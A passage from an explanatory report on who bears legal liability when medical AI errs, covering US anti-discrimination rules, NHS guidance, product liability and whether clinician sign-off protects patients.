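US anti-discrimination law puts a duty on the hospital instead of the developer. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care, to tools that support decisions about patient care, from paper flowcharts to AI. From May 2025, the rule required hospitals and other recipients of federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A hospital that checked only whether its tools used race would have missed the bias in the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

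### When the model acts alone

If a model decides alone, no clinician's judgement about the patient is involved, so a claim would have to be against the hospital that used the model or the company that made it. NHS Resolution expects that claims involving AI are far more likely to be against the hospital. Clyde & Co reports that English hospital trusts have a *non-delegable* duty when they use AI, which means that a trust remains responsible for care even if someone else provides it. The patient would still have to show that the care was negligent, for instance because the trust used the model on a kind of patient nobody had tested it on, or ignored signs that its accuracy was falling. NHS Resolution therefore advises hospitals to record which version of a tool they were using at any time and to monitor its performance.

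A patient suing the manufacturer would usually have to show that the product was defective, and one wrong answer may not be enough to show this. IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic eye disease, would miss about 13 of every 100 patients who need a specialist even if it performed exactly as it did in the trial that supported its authorisation. A patient who lost their sight after such a miss might have no good claim against anyone.

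NHS Resolution also warns that product liability law may not cover harm that appears only years later. It recommends contracts that require manufacturers to carry insurance and that give hospitals a clear way to recover what they pay to patients.

A similar gap can appear even when a clinician is nominally in charge. *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* gives the example of a model that wrongly predicts where in the body a patient's cancer began. A pathologist who carelessly made the same mistake would be liable, but a physician who relied on approved software and could not check its prediction probably would not be. The paper, from 2023, analyzes two draft EU laws. The European Commission has since withdrawn one, and the other, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software as a product.

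### Is a signature a safeguard?

Hospitals can require a clinician to approve every decision a model makes. Supporters argue that a named clinician may have information the model lacks, can explain the decision to the patient and has a personal reason to be careful. NHS Resolution accordingly tells clinicians to check a model's result before acting on it and to record why they followed or overrode it.

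Critics reply that someone who cannot detect a model's errors will take the blame for them without preventing them. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours the researcher Ben Green's proposal that institutions be required to justify and evaluate a system before using it, and submit it for democratic review, instead of relying on individuals to catch its mistakes. The Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, wants doctors not to become liable automatically when a tool that someone else developed, supplied or introduced contributes to harm (eWeek, *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*). Physicians are divided on whether they or developers should be liable (*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*).

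The evidence strongly supports the critics when reviewers have little time or no extra information. Doctors who reviewed the cost model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied corrected almost none of its bias, and in Liu and Wu's trial, giving physicians full responsibility did not make them more accurate. The same doubt applies to laws that require a clinician to review insurers' refusals. A clinician's signature is more likely to protect patients when the clinician has examined them and is free to disagree with the model.

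If a hospital's reviewers correct few of the model's errors, the main effect of the clinician's signature is to determine whom the patient can sue. Patients need someone to claim against, but it could be the hospital or the manufacturer instead of the clinician. Either could accept liability for the model's decisions in advance, and would then have a financial reason to monitor them.
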